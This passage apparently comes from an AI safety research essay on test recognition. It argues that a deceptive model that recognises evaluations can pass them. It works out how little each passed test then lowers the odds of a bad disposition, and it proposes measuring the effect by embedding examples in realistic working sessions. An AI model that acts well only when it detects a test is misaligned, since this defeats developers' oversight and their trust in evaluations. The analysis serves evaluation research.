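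Recognition also limits what a developer can learn from passed tests. *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* argues that reinforcement learning from human feedback can't remove a deceptive character, because that character behaves well while someone is watching. One commenter objected that training doesn't favour a character who never appears in it over the well-behaved one. This seems right, but it means only that the odds between the two stay the same.

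Suppose a bad character fails half of the tests it doesn't recognise and passes the rest, while a good character passes every test. If the bad character recognises none of the tests, each pass lowers the developer's log-odds that it is present by one bit, and 100 passes lower them by 100 bits. If it recognises nine tests out of ten, each pass lowers them by only 0.074 bits, and 100 passes lower them by 7.4 bits. A long record of passed tests could therefore leave a disposition far more probable than the limits for a large context window allow.

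One way to measure the effect would be to present the same examples both as an obvious list and spread over a realistic working session. Ding and colleagues' method of copying a session would suit this if the copy received a natural next request instead of a question marked as unrelated. The model's choice of tool could then show which disposition it was following, as in Geng and colleagues' experiments. If the switching points differed between the list and the session, the count from the list couldn't serve as a safety limit for deployment.
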